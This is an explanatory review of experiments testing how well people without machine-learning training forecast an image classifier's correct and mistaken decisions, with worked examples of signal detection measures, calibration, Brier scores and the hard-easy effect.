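# How well people without machine-learning training forecast an AI classifier's correct and mistaken decisions, and how confident they are

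## The forecasting task and how confidence is compared with accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels such as "cat" or "train" to pictures. A few experiments have tested how well people can forecast these labels. Before seeing the classifier's decision, participants look at a picture, predict which label the classifier will give it, and rate how sure they are. Most participants are lay users, meaning people without machine-learning training, though some studies recruit people with a general technical background. People generally forecast the classifier's correct decisions fairly well and its mistakes badly.

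Researchers use forecasting as a test of understanding. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) reason in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that someone who understands how a system works should be able to predict its output. Researchers also have a practical motive. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, expect people to work more effectively with AI-based systems when they can predict the likely failures. Successfully forecasting a classifier's mistakes is much better evidence of understanding than forecasting its correct decisions, because a good classifier is usually right, and anyone who can see a cat can guess that the classifier will report one without knowing how it works.

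### From score to decision

The experiments mostly use convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from thousands of labelled pictures which visual patterns go with which label. A network that detects cats computes a classification score between 0 and 1 for the label "cat" for each new picture, and a cat counts as detected only if the score is above a threshold that someone has set. With a threshold of 0.4, pictures that score 0.42 and 0.83 are both labelled "cat", while a picture that scores 0.38 is not. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed cats but more foxes reported as cats. Alqaraawi and colleagues gave each label its own threshold because their network performed better on some labels than on others. For each label, they chose the value that best balanced missed objects against false reports on the training pictures.

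Four outcomes follow.

| | Classifier reports a cat | Classifier does not report a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Cat in the picture | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| No cat in the picture | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Engineers sometimes call the score the machine's confidence, which is different from a participant's confidence in a forecast. Participants usually see neither the picture's score nor the threshold.

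Participants sometimes see a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that counted most for the classifier's decision. Alqaraawi and colleagues used a method that works back from the network's output through its layers to give each part of the image a relevance score. Red areas supported the label and blue areas counted against it. On a cat picture, the red might fall on the ears and the outline of the back. In one pair of their examples, the map highlighted the rails in a picture of a train, and edges that look like rails in a picture that the network wrongly labelled "train". A viewer could reasonably conclude that the network recognises trains by their rails, and could then expect mistakes on other pictures with parallel lines. Maps are far less useful when the network misses an object. If it found little evidence of a cat, there is little to highlight, and the viewer still has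 to work out what was lacking.

### Three questions about one picture

Suppose a classifier is given a picture of a black cat in deep shadow. People easily confuse three questions: whether the picture shows a cat, whether the classifier will report one, and, once its decision is on the screen, whether that decision is right.

Glasgow and colleagues used a classifier that sorted sports photographs into baseball and not baseball. On every trial, participants first said whether they thought the image was about baseball, then forecast the classifier's answer. Both answers are needed to interpret a forecast, because accuracy alone does not show whether a participant foresaw an error. For example, if a classifier labels a fox as a cat, a participant who also mistakes the fox for a cat and forecasts "cat" is right, but expected the classifier to be correct. A participant who recognised the fox and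 still forecast "cat" did foresee the error.

Judging a decision that is already visible is also a different skill from forecasting one, and a person may be very good at one and very bad at the other. If the detector reports no cat when a cat is plainly there, good eyesight is enough to catch the mistake, but forecasting that mistake takes some knowledge of the detector.

### The always-right rule and the mix of outcomes

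Each block in the experiment by Glasgow and colleagues had 20 images, ten of baseball and ten of other things. The classifier was correct on 14 of them and made three false positives and three false negatives. For the cat detector, the equivalent would be seven cats correctly identified, seven other images correctly rejected, and six mistakes.

A participant who follows the always-right rule decides whether there is a cat, then forecasts that the classifier will agree. If the participant judges this reliably, the rule correctly forecasts all 14 of the classifier's correct decisions and none of its 6 errors, for a score of 70%. Glasgow and colleagues therefore treat 70% as chance performance in their task. A participant who scores 65% does better than a coin toss, which would score 50%, but worse than a rule that requires no thought about the classifier.

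The experimenters chose the 70% deliberately. Their classifier was right more than 90% of the time on its image collection, but they included a higher share of mistakes in the test. Alqaraawi and colleagues used an even higher share in an experiment with cats and horses, where the network was correct on only six of 14 images. The table shows how an imaginary participant who correctly forecasts 80% of the classifier's correct decisions and 40% of its mistakes would do under each mix.

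| Share of classifier decisions that are correct | Always-right rule | Imaginary participant |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 76% |
| 70%, as in Glasgow and colleagues | 70% | 68% |
| 43%, as in Alqaraawi and colleagues | 43% | 57% |

The participant's ability is the same in every row, yet their accuracy is far below the rule's in the first row and well above it in the last. Overall accuracy is therefore not comparable between experiments with different mixes of correct and mistaken classifier decisions, and researchers need to report accuracy separately for each type.

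### Sensitivity and bias

If accuracy is reported separately for the classifier's correct and mistaken decisions, a participant who forecast a mistake on every picture would score 100% on the mistakes without showing any insight. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, addresses this by separating sensitivity from bias. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the pictures the classifier will get wrong from those it will get right. Bias is the general tendency to forecast a mistake.

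Two proportions are enough to compute both. The hit rate H is the share of the classifier's mistakes that the participant forecast as mistakes. The false-alarm rate F is the share of its correct decisions that the participant wrongly forecast as mistakes. The measure of sensitivity, d' (say "d prime"), is

d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A d' of zero means no ability to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

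The imaginary participant in the table has H = 0.40 and F = 0.20, which gives d' = −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59. A second person who forecasts 80% of the mistakes but only 40% of the correct decisions has H = 0.80 and F = 0.60, so d' is 0.84 − 0.25, again 0.59. The two are equally good at telling mistakes from correct decisions, but they differ in bias, which is usually measured by c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Here c is about +0.55 for the first person, who is slow to expect mistakes, and −0.55 for the second, who expects them readily.

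Poor accuracy on errors has at least two possible causes. People may have no idea which pictures the classifier will get wrong (low sensitivity), or they may have some idea but assume too readily that it will be right (bias). This distinction matters in practice because a warning that the classifier often fails could change the bias without changing the sensitivity. To measure sensitivity on pictures without a cat, an experiment must include true negatives as well as false positives, because otherwise there is no false-alarm rate for those pictures.

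### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

The standard terms for describing confidence come from research on probability judgement. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a person as calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of statements that are true matches the probability the person gave them. For example, about 80% of the forecasts made with 80% confidence should turn out right. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident at that level, and if 95% do, the person is underconfident. A common summary measure is average confidence minus the share of right answers, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

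Discrimination is the ability to be more confident in correct forecasts than in wrong ones. Someone who says "60%" every time and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

Here are ten invented forecasts for the cat detector. The stated probability is how likely the participant thinks their own forecast is to be right. It should be at least 0.5, because a participant who thinks their forecast is probably wrong should switch to the other one.

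| Picture | Outcome | Forecast | Stated probability | Forecast right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby on a sofa | TP | cat | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| Kitten facing the camera | TP | cat | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| Empty street | TN | no cat | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| Cat curled up in a basket | FN | cat | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| Cat behind a fence | TP | cat | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| Fox with pricked ears | FP | cat | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
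| Fur cushion on a chair | FP | no cat | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| Black cat at dusk | FN | cat | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| Small dog in a field | TN | no cat | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| Cat seen from behind | TP | no cat | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |

This participant's average confidence is 0.76, but six of the ten forecasts are right, so the participant is overconfident by 16 percentage points. Discrimination is weak because average confidence is only slightly higher on the right forecasts (0.78) than on the wrong ones (0.73).

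The last column is used to calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right forecast as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The ten squared errors sum to 2.52, so the score is 0.252. Answering 0.5 every time, which conveys no information, would have scored 0.25. The participant's stated probabilities did slightly worse than that, even though the forecasts themselves were more accurate than coin flips.

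Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a way of dividing this score, which they credit to Murphy, into three parts. In the example the division runs

0.252 = 0.240 + 0.027 − 0.015.

The 0.240 depends only on how many forecasts were right (0.6 × 0.4). The 0.027 is the penalty for poor calibration. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the share of forecasts that were right at each confidence level, averaged over the ten forecasts. The 0.015 is a credit for discrimination, which Murphy called resolution. It grows as the share of right forecasts at each confidence level moves further from the overall share.

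Ten forecasts are far too few to judge a real person's calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated an assessor who gave a probability of 0.8 when 0.7 was warranted and 0.2 when 0.35 was. Preliminary results suggested that such a person could look perfectly calibrated in as many as half of all 100-item tests. Experimenters usually pool forecasts from many participants instead. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that pooling can cause serious bias when many people answer the same few items, because a handful of deceptive items can then dominate the result. Classifier experiments risk this bias because their participants all judge the same short set of pictures.

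### What a verbal rating can show

All of these calculations need probabilities, which most of the forecasting experiments did not collect. Alqaraawi and colleagues used a four-point verbal scale, on which the typical answer was "slightly confident". Glasgow and colleagues used a scale from 1 (no confidence) to 7 (extremely high confidence).

Verbal confidence ratings such as "slightly confident" don't correspond to fixed percentages. Suppose participants are right 60% of the time and say they feel "slightly confident". They are calibrated if they mean a 60% chance of being right, but overconfident by 20 percentage points if they mean 80%. The rating doesn't show which they mean, and averaging over more participants doesn't help. Glasgow and colleagues were therefore right to leave open whether their data showed overconfidence.

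Researchers can still use verbal ratings to check whether people choose higher ratings when their forecasts are right. This is a test of discrimination, and it needs only the order of the categories. Researchers can also compare groups. In their review of early experiments on hearing speech through noise, Lichtenstein and colleagues note that a verbal scale could not establish whether any listener was well calibrated but could reveal shifts between conditions.

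Other recent work on people and AI does calculate calibration. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 128 participants predict people's incomes in 20 tasks without AI help. They measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy with the expected calibration error, an average distance between the two across confidence levels. They classed 90.6% of the participants as overconfident and 0.8% as underconfident. Twenty answers are weak evidence about any one person, but an imbalance that large is hard to explain as noise. The result does not carry over to forecasts of what a machine will do, because these participants were judging their own answers about incomes.

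### The hard-easy effect

Overconfidence tends to grow as questions get harder, and on very easy questions it often turns into underconfidence. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff highlighted it in 1977, in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% of the questions right and underconfident when they got more. The earlier review by Lichtenstein and colleagues also shows that people lowered their confidence on harder material, but not by enough. Across 16 of their experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

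There is a serious statistical objection to using the hard-easy effect to explain confident failures on a classifier's errors, which are the hard items of any forecasting test. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that the confidence scale alone pushes results toward this effect. When confidence runs from 50% to 100%, a group that gets half its answers right cannot look underconfident, and a group that gets every answer right cannot look overconfident. Accuracy is also used twice, to measure difficulty and to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy. If four groups all have a true accuracy and a confidence of 75%, but by chance score 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, the groups that scored 80% will seem underconfident and those that scored 70% will seem overconfident. Regression to the mean adds to the pattern.

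In 17 samples from the researchers' own laboratory, each 10-point rise in accuracy was associated with a fall of about 6 points in overconfidence before any corrections. The fall shrank to about 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after corrections for the ends of the scale and for using accuracy twice, once on its own and once in calculating overconfidence. The researchers urge caution because each correction rests on assumptions.

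Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turned the objection into a proof. Write d for the share of right answers on a test and f for average confidence. The hard-easy effect is then a negative covariance between d and the gap f − d, and

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d).

This is negative whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, which is nearly always. Even judges whose confidence is exactly right on every question will show the effect, because they score better on some tests than others by chance. Merkle concludes that the effect cannot support any particular theory of how people arrive at their confidence.

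Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of questions that experimenters had selected with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined domain. Average confidence was 73% in both, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. A forecasting test with extra classifier mistakes resembles the selected sets. Someone whose confidence suits a classifier that is right nine times in ten will look overconfident when the experimenter picks cases so that it is right seven times in ten.

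Sorting the forecasts by outcome afterwards has an even stronger effect. A participant who follows the always-right rule on the 20-image test and says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated overall. But they are underconfident by 30 points on the 14 correct decisions and overconfident by 70 points on the six errors, even though they judged the detector's reliability correctly.

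## Forecasting a cat and horse detector

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to forecast whether a neural network would recognise a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether saliency maps help people understand a network. They found a small benefit, but participants forecast the network's mistakes less accurately than chance.

### The network and the test pictures

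The network was a VGG16, an image classifier design from 2014. Alqaraawi and colleagues took a version already trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, and trained it further on photographs from the PASCAL collection, which covers 20 kinds of object. They deliberately stopped short of the best achievable performance, because they wanted to see whether people could learn the network's limitations as well as its strengths. Its average precision was 0.91 on the training pictures and 0.74 on pictures held back from training. (Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the scores rank pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't.)

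All 14 test pictures came from the held-back set. They included three true positives, two false negatives and two false positives for each animal, and no true negatives.

Alqaraawi and colleagues also controlled how difficult the pictures were. In pilot studies, participants could easily forecast the network's decision when the score was high, but could hardly forecast it when the score was close to the threshold. The researchers therefore drew the test pictures at random from those with mid-range scores, where they expected people's performance to vary most. "Mid-range" can't mean the same thing for misses as for detections, because an animal that the network missed has a score below the threshold by definition. The accuracy figures describe pictures of middling difficulty and may not hold for the pictures that such a network would process in ordinary use.

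### What participants saw and did

Each test picture came with 12 examples of how the network had handled similar pictures: six true positives, three false negatives and three false positives. To find similar pictures, the researchers used the network's internal description of each picture, a long list of numbers from its second-to-last layer. They picked training pictures whose lists closely matched the test picture's. They thought people would learn more from examples that resembled the test picture, particularly if they could compare successes with failures.

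Participants always saw six correct detections and three misses, however often the network detected horses in similar pictures. They could look for differences between the successes and the failures, but they couldn't learn which was more common. For a picture of a half-hidden horse, the most useful thing to know is how often the network misses horses in pictures like it. If eleven of the twelve closest matches were misses, a participant who saw those twelve would have a strong clue that the network would miss this horse too.

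The 64 participants were split evenly into four groups. Two groups saw a saliency map next to each example and two did not. Within each pair, one group saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest scores for each example. Everyone had the same test pictures and examples. The maps appeared only with the examples, so participants had to work out from them what the network responds to and then apply that to the test picture.

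For every test picture, participants forecast whether the network would recognise the animal and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They also listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to and two or three they thought it ignored. They received £8 for taking part, plus £0.50 for each correct forecast. Alqaraawi (2022) adds in his doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, that participants first went through a short tutorial and learned how they had done only at the end. They could study the examples but couldn't learn from their wrong forecasts as they went.

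### Accuracy on correct and mistaken decisions

On average, participants got about eight of the 14 forecasts right. The table compares their accuracy with that of four simple strategies that require no knowledge of the network. The paper reports only the participants' accuracy on each outcome, and the other figures follow from the mix of test pictures.

| | TP (6 pictures) | FP (4 pictures) | FN (4 pictures) | All 14 |
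|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79.4% | 46.9% | 36.7% | 57.9% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always-right rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42.9% |
| Forecasting "recognised" every time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Expecting a correct decision at random 67.3% of the time | 67.3% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 47.5% |

Participants forecast the network's correct decisions much better than its mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe the results on both kinds of mistake as worse than chance, meaning below 50%, but the evidence for this is much stronger for false negatives than for false positives. Each figure comes from 256 forecasts (64 people and four pictures). Even if all 256 were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so the 46.9% for false positives is indistinguishable from chance.

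Forecasting "recognised" every time would have scored 71.4% and earned a £5 bonus, while the average participant earned about £4.05. Participants could have found this strategy by counting, because the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12 examples. The strategy works only because the test had no true negatives, so participants' lower earnings do not show that they were foolish. In an ordinary collection, most pictures contain no horse, and forecasting "horse" for all of them would nearly always be wrong.

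### Why accuracy on mistakes fell below half

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that participants may have overestimated the network's accuracy on difficult pictures. Participants expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%.

The 67.3% is not separate evidence, because it can be calculated from the accuracy figures. For a picture that contains the animal, expecting a correct decision means forecasting "recognised". Participants did so for 79.4% of the true positives and 63.3% of the false negatives. For a picture without the animal, it means forecasting "not recognised", which they did for 53.1% of the false positives. Weighting these by the number of pictures gives

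(6 × 79.4 + 4 × 63.3 + 4 × 53.1) / 14 = 67.3.

This calculation assumes that participants could tell whether the animal was there. Unlike Glasgow and colleagues, the researchers didn't ask.

The rest of the analysis in this part uses only the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper. Someone who predicted a correct decision 67.3% of the time, choosing those occasions at random, would be right on 67.3% of the correct decisions but only 32.7% of the mistakes, because they would predict few mistakes (last row of the table). The participants did better than this on every outcome, so they had some idea of which pictures the classifier would get wrong. Their accuracy on mistakes was below half because they expected mistakes far less often than they occurred in the test.

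Signal detection theory makes it possible to put a number on each part. For pictures that contain the animal, participants forecast a miss for 36.7% of the false negatives (the hit rate) and 20.6% of the true positives (the false-alarm rate), so

d' = z(0.367) − z(0.206) = −0.34 + 0.82 = 0.48.

The bias measure, c, is +0.58, which means that participants were reluctant to predict a miss. Their sensitivity, d', is 0.48, which is above zero but low. Under the theory's usual assumptions, if people with this sensitivity saw two horse pictures and knew that the network had missed the horse in exactly one, they would identify the picture with the miss about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

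Participants would not have done better without their bias towards "recognised". With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have been right on about 60% of the false negatives, a large improvement, but they would have been right on only about 60% of the true positives, down from 79.4%. Their accuracy across the ten pictures that contained an animal would have dropped from 62.3% to about 60%. Leaning towards "recognised" is sensible when people can barely tell hits from misses and hits are more common. The participants' main problem on these pictures was that they couldn't predict well enough when the network would miss an animal, and a warning to be more suspicious wouldn't have solved it.

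The same analysis can't be done for the false positives, because it needs forecasts for true negatives (pictures that the network correctly rejected), which the experiment didn't collect. Participants forecast "recognised" for 46.9% of the pictures in which the network wrongly reported an animal. If they would have said the same for 46.9% of the correctly rejected pictures, d' would be zero, and their forecasts would contain no information about false positives. If they would have said it for only 10%, d' would be 1.2, which would show some ability to spot the sort of picture that fools the network.

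The pictures without an animal are also the only reason participants did worse overall than the strategy of always forecasting "recognised". On the ten pictures with an animal, participants did slightly better than that strategy (62.3% against 60%). On the other four, they were right less than half the time, while the strategy was right every time. The network had wrongly labelled every picture without the animal that participants saw, whether as an example or as a test. A participant who noticed this could have got all four right without understanding anything about the network.

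### What the saliency maps changed

Participants who saw saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, a difference of about 0.8 of a picture out of 14. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 11 percentage points. Alqaraawi also reports two earlier comparisons, with different ways of choosing examples, in which maps made no significant difference, so the benefit in this experiment is best treated as tentative. Bar charts of the network's scores had no significant effect on accuracy, with or without maps.

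Alqaraawi and colleagues don't directly compare the groups with and without maps on each outcome, but their conclusion contains enough information to reconstruct the comparison. It gives accuracies of 43.8% on false negatives and 49.2% on false positives, which are higher than the figures for all participants. These figures come straight after a sentence about accuracy with maps, so they probably describe the 32 participants who saw maps. The numbers are consistent with this. If 32 people each forecast four pictures for each type of mistake, they make 128 forecasts per type, and 56 and 63 right forecasts out of 128 round to the published percentages. Subtracting these counts from the totals for all participants gives the figures for those without maps.

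| | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 79.7% (153 of 192) | 79.2% (152 of 192) |
| FP | 49.2% (63 of 128) | 44.5% (57 of 128) |
| FN | 43.8% (56 of 128) | 29.7% (38 of 128) |
| All | 60.7% (272 of 448) | 55.1% (247 of 448) |

If the assumption is right, nearly all of the benefit came from forecasting the network's mistakes. Participants with maps made 25 more correct forecasts than those without. Eighteen of these were on false negatives, six on false positives and one on a true positive.

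For pictures containing the animal, d' was about 0.67 with maps and 0.28 without, while the bias was only somewhat smaller with maps. On these figures, the maps helped people tell which animals the network would miss. Expecting more mistakes could alone have raised overall accuracy, because mistakes made up more than half of the test, but it would also have lowered accuracy on the true positives, which didn't fall.

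The gain on false negatives is uncertain because the test had only four missed animals. If 18 more of the participants with maps had forecast a miss on just one of those pictures, that would have been enough to produce the whole gain. A simple significance test on the 256 forecasts would give a p-value of about 0.02, but it would treat forecasts by the same person, and forecasts about the same picture, as independent. The test would also have been chosen after seeing where the difference lay.

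The gain was mostly on misses, which is also surprising because the maps for missed animals highlight very little. Participants may have learned from the maps of successful detections instead. If the maps for recognised horses repeatedly highlight the legs, a viewer may expect the network to miss a horse whose legs aren't visible. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

The maps had a much clearer effect on what participants wrote about the network. The researchers separated features found in a particular part of the picture, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, from more general ones, such as colour, background or lighting. Features of the first kind, which a map can highlight, made up 83.9% of those mentioned by participants who saw maps, compared with 54.6% for those who didn't. For horses, participants who saw maps mentioned legs, outline, tail and belly much more often,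 and background and colour less often.

So the maps changed people's ideas about what the network uses far more than they improved their forecasts. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why knowing the features might not be enough to forecast the network's decisions. A map describes one picture, and the same feature can look very different in another, where the animal may be smaller or face the other way. A viewer who knows that the network responds to a cat's nose still doesn't know how far the score would fall if the nose were hidden, or whether visible ears would make up for it. The network may also respond to properties of the whole picture, such as contrast. A map can't highlight these, so it may draw people's attention away from them.

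A different explanation for the poor forecasts is projection, in which people assume the network will see what they see. Alqaraawi raises this possibility in his thesis, but the forecasts in this experiment can't show whether it is correct.

### Whether participants were overconfident

These participants expected the network to be right much more often than it was, which is different from being overconfident about their own forecasts. Someone might forecast, with low confidence, that the network will recognise a half-hidden horse. If the network misses the horse, they overestimated it, but their low confidence was appropriate.

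Participants may not have overestimated the network in general. It was correct on 42.9% of the test pictures because the researchers chose that proportion. On an unselected collection it would be correct far more often, if only because most pictures contain neither animal and are easy to reject. Participants who expected it to be right about two-thirds of the time were too optimistic about this test. Half of the examples they saw were mistakes, which gave them some warning, but the examples were meant to illustrate different outcomes, and participants had no reason to treat them as an estimate of how often the network fails.

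The confidence ratings give little evidence of overconfidence. The median was 3 on the four-point scale, or "slightly confident". Alqaraawi and colleagues describe confidence as "still quite low" and attribute this to the difficulty of the task, which would mean participants knew they were partly guessing. But 3 out of 4 could also seem rather high for people who were right 58% of the time. Because the scale was verbal, the ratings can't establish which interpretation is right.

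The researchers' analysis also doesn't show whether people were more confident when they were right, because it added up each participant's 14 ratings and compared the totals across the four groups. A participant who answered 4 on seven right forecasts and 2 on seven wrong ones would have a total of 42 and perfect discrimination. A participant who answered 3 every time would have the same total with no discrimination.

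Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.77), even though the groups with maps were more accurate. People may still have noticed an improvement, because the maps added less than one correct forecast per person, and a four-point scale is probably too coarse to register that. The bonus also depended on the forecasts and not on the confidence ratings, so participants had no financial reason to think hard about how sure they were.

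Alqaraawi and colleagues provide a link to their data. If the files keep each confidence rating together with its forecast, other researchers could test whether participants were more confident when they were right, without recruiting anyone new. They could take all the cases in which a participant forecast "recognised" for a picture that contained the animal. By the published percentages, there are about 467 of these. In 305 the forecast was right, and in 162 it was wrong because the network missed the animal. They should compare only forecasts with the same answer, because people may feel surer when they say "recognised" than when they say "not recognised". If the ratings were higher for the 305 than for the 162, participants had some sense of when their forecast was likely to fail.

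Measuring overconfidence would take a new experiment that asked participants for probabilities and used a more natural mix of correct and mistaken decisions.

### How far the results carry

Alqaraawi and colleagues ran no statistical test on the differences between outcomes, and they say that their design doesn't support conclusions about how people perform on each type. Besides lacking true negatives, the design didn't fully balance the order of the pictures. Half of the participants started with cats and half with horses, but each outcome may not have appeared equally often early and late in the test. If the missed animals tended to come early, for example, inexperience could explain some of the poor performance on them.

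The small number of pictures is a bigger problem than the number of participants. With 64 people, the researchers could estimate fairly well how people respond to these 14 pictures. They had much less evidence about how people respond to missed animals in general, because the pictures included only two missed cats and two missed horses. Recruiting more participants for the same pictures wouldn't have helped with this. The researchers used just two animals because people in the pilot studies found it very confusing when the object in question kept changing, and had little chance to learn how the network handled any one object.

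The results might also differ with another network or type of map. A more accurate network would make fewer mistakes, and they might be easier or harder to foresee. The researchers chose their mapping method partly because most pilot participants preferred its maps, which trace the contours of objects, to those of another method that highlights patches. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three other mapping methods in a study with 166 participants, and still describes the best way to evaluate such maps as an open question.

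Finally, these participants were not typical lay users. The recruitment criteria in Alqaraawi's thesis required a degree in computing or engineering because the study used concepts such as neural networks, classification scores and pixels. The researchers didn't check whether participants knew anything about machine learning, so some may have had training in it. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest repeating the study with lay users and with machine-learning experts. Lay users might do worse if they found the scores and maps harder to interpret, although an engineering degree doesn't obviously help people predict which horses a network will miss. The experiment had no less technical group for comparison.

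## Practice with feedback: forecasting a classifier of sports images

The participants who forecast the cat and horse detector's decisions got no feedback until the end, so they couldn't improve by trial and error. In two other experiments, researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory gave participants feedback after every forecast. Practice alone helped very little. Participants did better when they also saw pictures that the classifier treats as similar, but even then they did only about as well as the always-right rule.

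### A four-point gain after 137 pictures

*Mental models of AI-based systems* (Bos, Glasgow and colleagues, 2019) describes the first experiment, in which participants' forecasts were right 69% of the time at the start and 73% after 137 trials with feedback. Three years later, however, Glasgow and other members of the team summarised the result by writing that people "did not learn to predict classifier performance over several trials".

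The two accounts are compatible. A rise of four percentage points is one more right forecast in every 25, a small gain for 137 rounds of practice. A score can also rise without participants learning which pictures the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier is right on 75% of the pictures, and a participant expects a mistake on 12% of them, chosen at random. They will be right about 69% of the time. If feedback convinces them that the classifier is usually right, and they now expect a mistake on only 4% of the pictures, still at random, their score rises to 73% because their bias has changed, even though their sensitivity is still zero.

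Scores also vary from one set of pictures to the next. In the 2022 experiment, the average score of participants who received only feedback rose by seven points between the first and second sets of 20 pictures, then fell by three points in the third. The 2019 participants' four-point rise is well within that range, so it is too small to show that they had learned to predict the classifier's mistakes.

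### Adding pictures that the classifier treats as similar

For the second experiment, Glasgow and colleagues recruited 149 people aged 24 to 69 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About two-thirds had no experience with image classifiers, although 11% had studied a computing subject at college. They were much closer to lay users than were the computing and engineering graduates who forecast a classifier's decisions about cats and horses.

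The baseball classifier had two parts. The first was a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The researchers had removed its last ten layers, so it output 4,096 numbers describing each picture's visual features instead of the name of an object. The second part, a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, learned from these numbers to separate baseball pictures from others. Of the 9,023 pictures in the collection, 4,750 were about baseball, including stadiums and baseball cards as well as games. Most of the rest showed other sports, such as soccer, basketball and lacrosse.

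To find similar pictures, the researchers reduced the 4,096 numbers to two with t-SNE, a method that maps similar items close together. A picture's neighbours were the four pictures closest to it on this map. Neighbours can provide information that isn't visible in the picture itself. If a photograph of a lacrosse player sits among photographs of baseball pitchers, its features probably resemble theirs, and the classifier may well mislabel it.

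Participants worked through three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they gave their own judgement, forecast the classifier's answer, rated their confidence and could explain their forecast, and then received feedback. The control group saw only the picture, while the other group also saw its four neighbours in the second and third blocks. Everyone received $15, and the best 35% in the last block received another $5.

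| Average number of right forecasts out of 20 | Control group | Group with neighbours | Always-right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (neither group saw neighbours) | 12.0 | 12.3 | 14 |
| Block 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14 |
| Block 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 14 |

The control group did better in the last block than in the first, but this is weak evidence of learning. The first block always contained the same pictures, which may have been harder, while the researchers varied the order of the second and third blocks. The control group's score also fell between the second and third blocks, when steady learning should have raised it. No group went without feedback, so the experiment can't show how much difference the feedback made.

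Even after 40 pictures with feedback, the control participants would have scored higher by always predicting that the classifier would agree with their own judgement. They recognised baseball correctly about 98% of the time, so this strategy would have earned them close to 14 points. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.4 points on each group's average in the last block. The control group's average was therefore clearly below 14, but the average of the group with neighbours was not clearly above it. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is much stronger (p < 0.0001).

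### How many mistakes participants foresaw

Falling short of 14 doesn't mean that participants had no insight. Compared with the always-right rule, a participant who judges the pictures correctly gains a point for every mistake they foresee and loses a point for every correct decision they wrongly doubt:

score = 14 + (mistakes foreseen) − (correct decisions doubted).

In the last block, the control group lost 1.2 points on balance by doubting the classifier, and the group with neighbours gained 0.3. The classifier was right more than twice as often as it was wrong, so doubting a picture at random would lose 0.4 points on average. Three random doubts would therefore produce the control group's score of 12.8. But a participant who doubted six pictures and was right about 2.4 of them on average would get the same score while showing a little insight, since six random doubts would be right only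 1.8 times on average.

Glasgow and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the classifier's correct and mistaken decisions. Their figures on participants' comments do allow a rough estimate, not given in the paper, of how often participants expected the classifier to disagree with them. In the last two blocks, participants commented on 64% of the pictures for which their forecast differed from their own judgement, and on 56% of those for which the two agreed. The overall rate was about 57%, much closer to the second figure, so participants expected few disagreements. The estimate is about three pictures per block, and at most five allowing for rounding, compared with the six mistakes the classifier made per block.

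The average score across both groups and both blocks was 13.6, so slightly more doubts were wrong than right. With three doubts per block, participants would have foreseen about 1.3 of the six mistakes (22%) and about 12.3 of the 14 correct decisions (88%). With five doubts, they would have foreseen about 2.3 mistakes, still well under half. This estimate is rough because participants sometimes misjudged the pictures themselves, but it matches the pattern in the cat and horse experiment. It also suggests that after 20 to 60 rounds of feedback, participants still expected only about half as many mistakes as the classifier made.

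### What participants took from the neighbours

The researchers compared the two groups picture by picture. Seeing neighbours helped most when many of them belonged to the class the classifier chose, and made forecasts worse when few did. Participants seem to have followed a simple rule of forecasting whatever most of the neighbours showed. The rule sometimes fails because the map reduces 4,096 numbers to two and loses a lot of information.

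The main clue was the mix of neighbours, which varied from picture to picture, unlike the fixed set of successes and failures in the cat and horse experiment.

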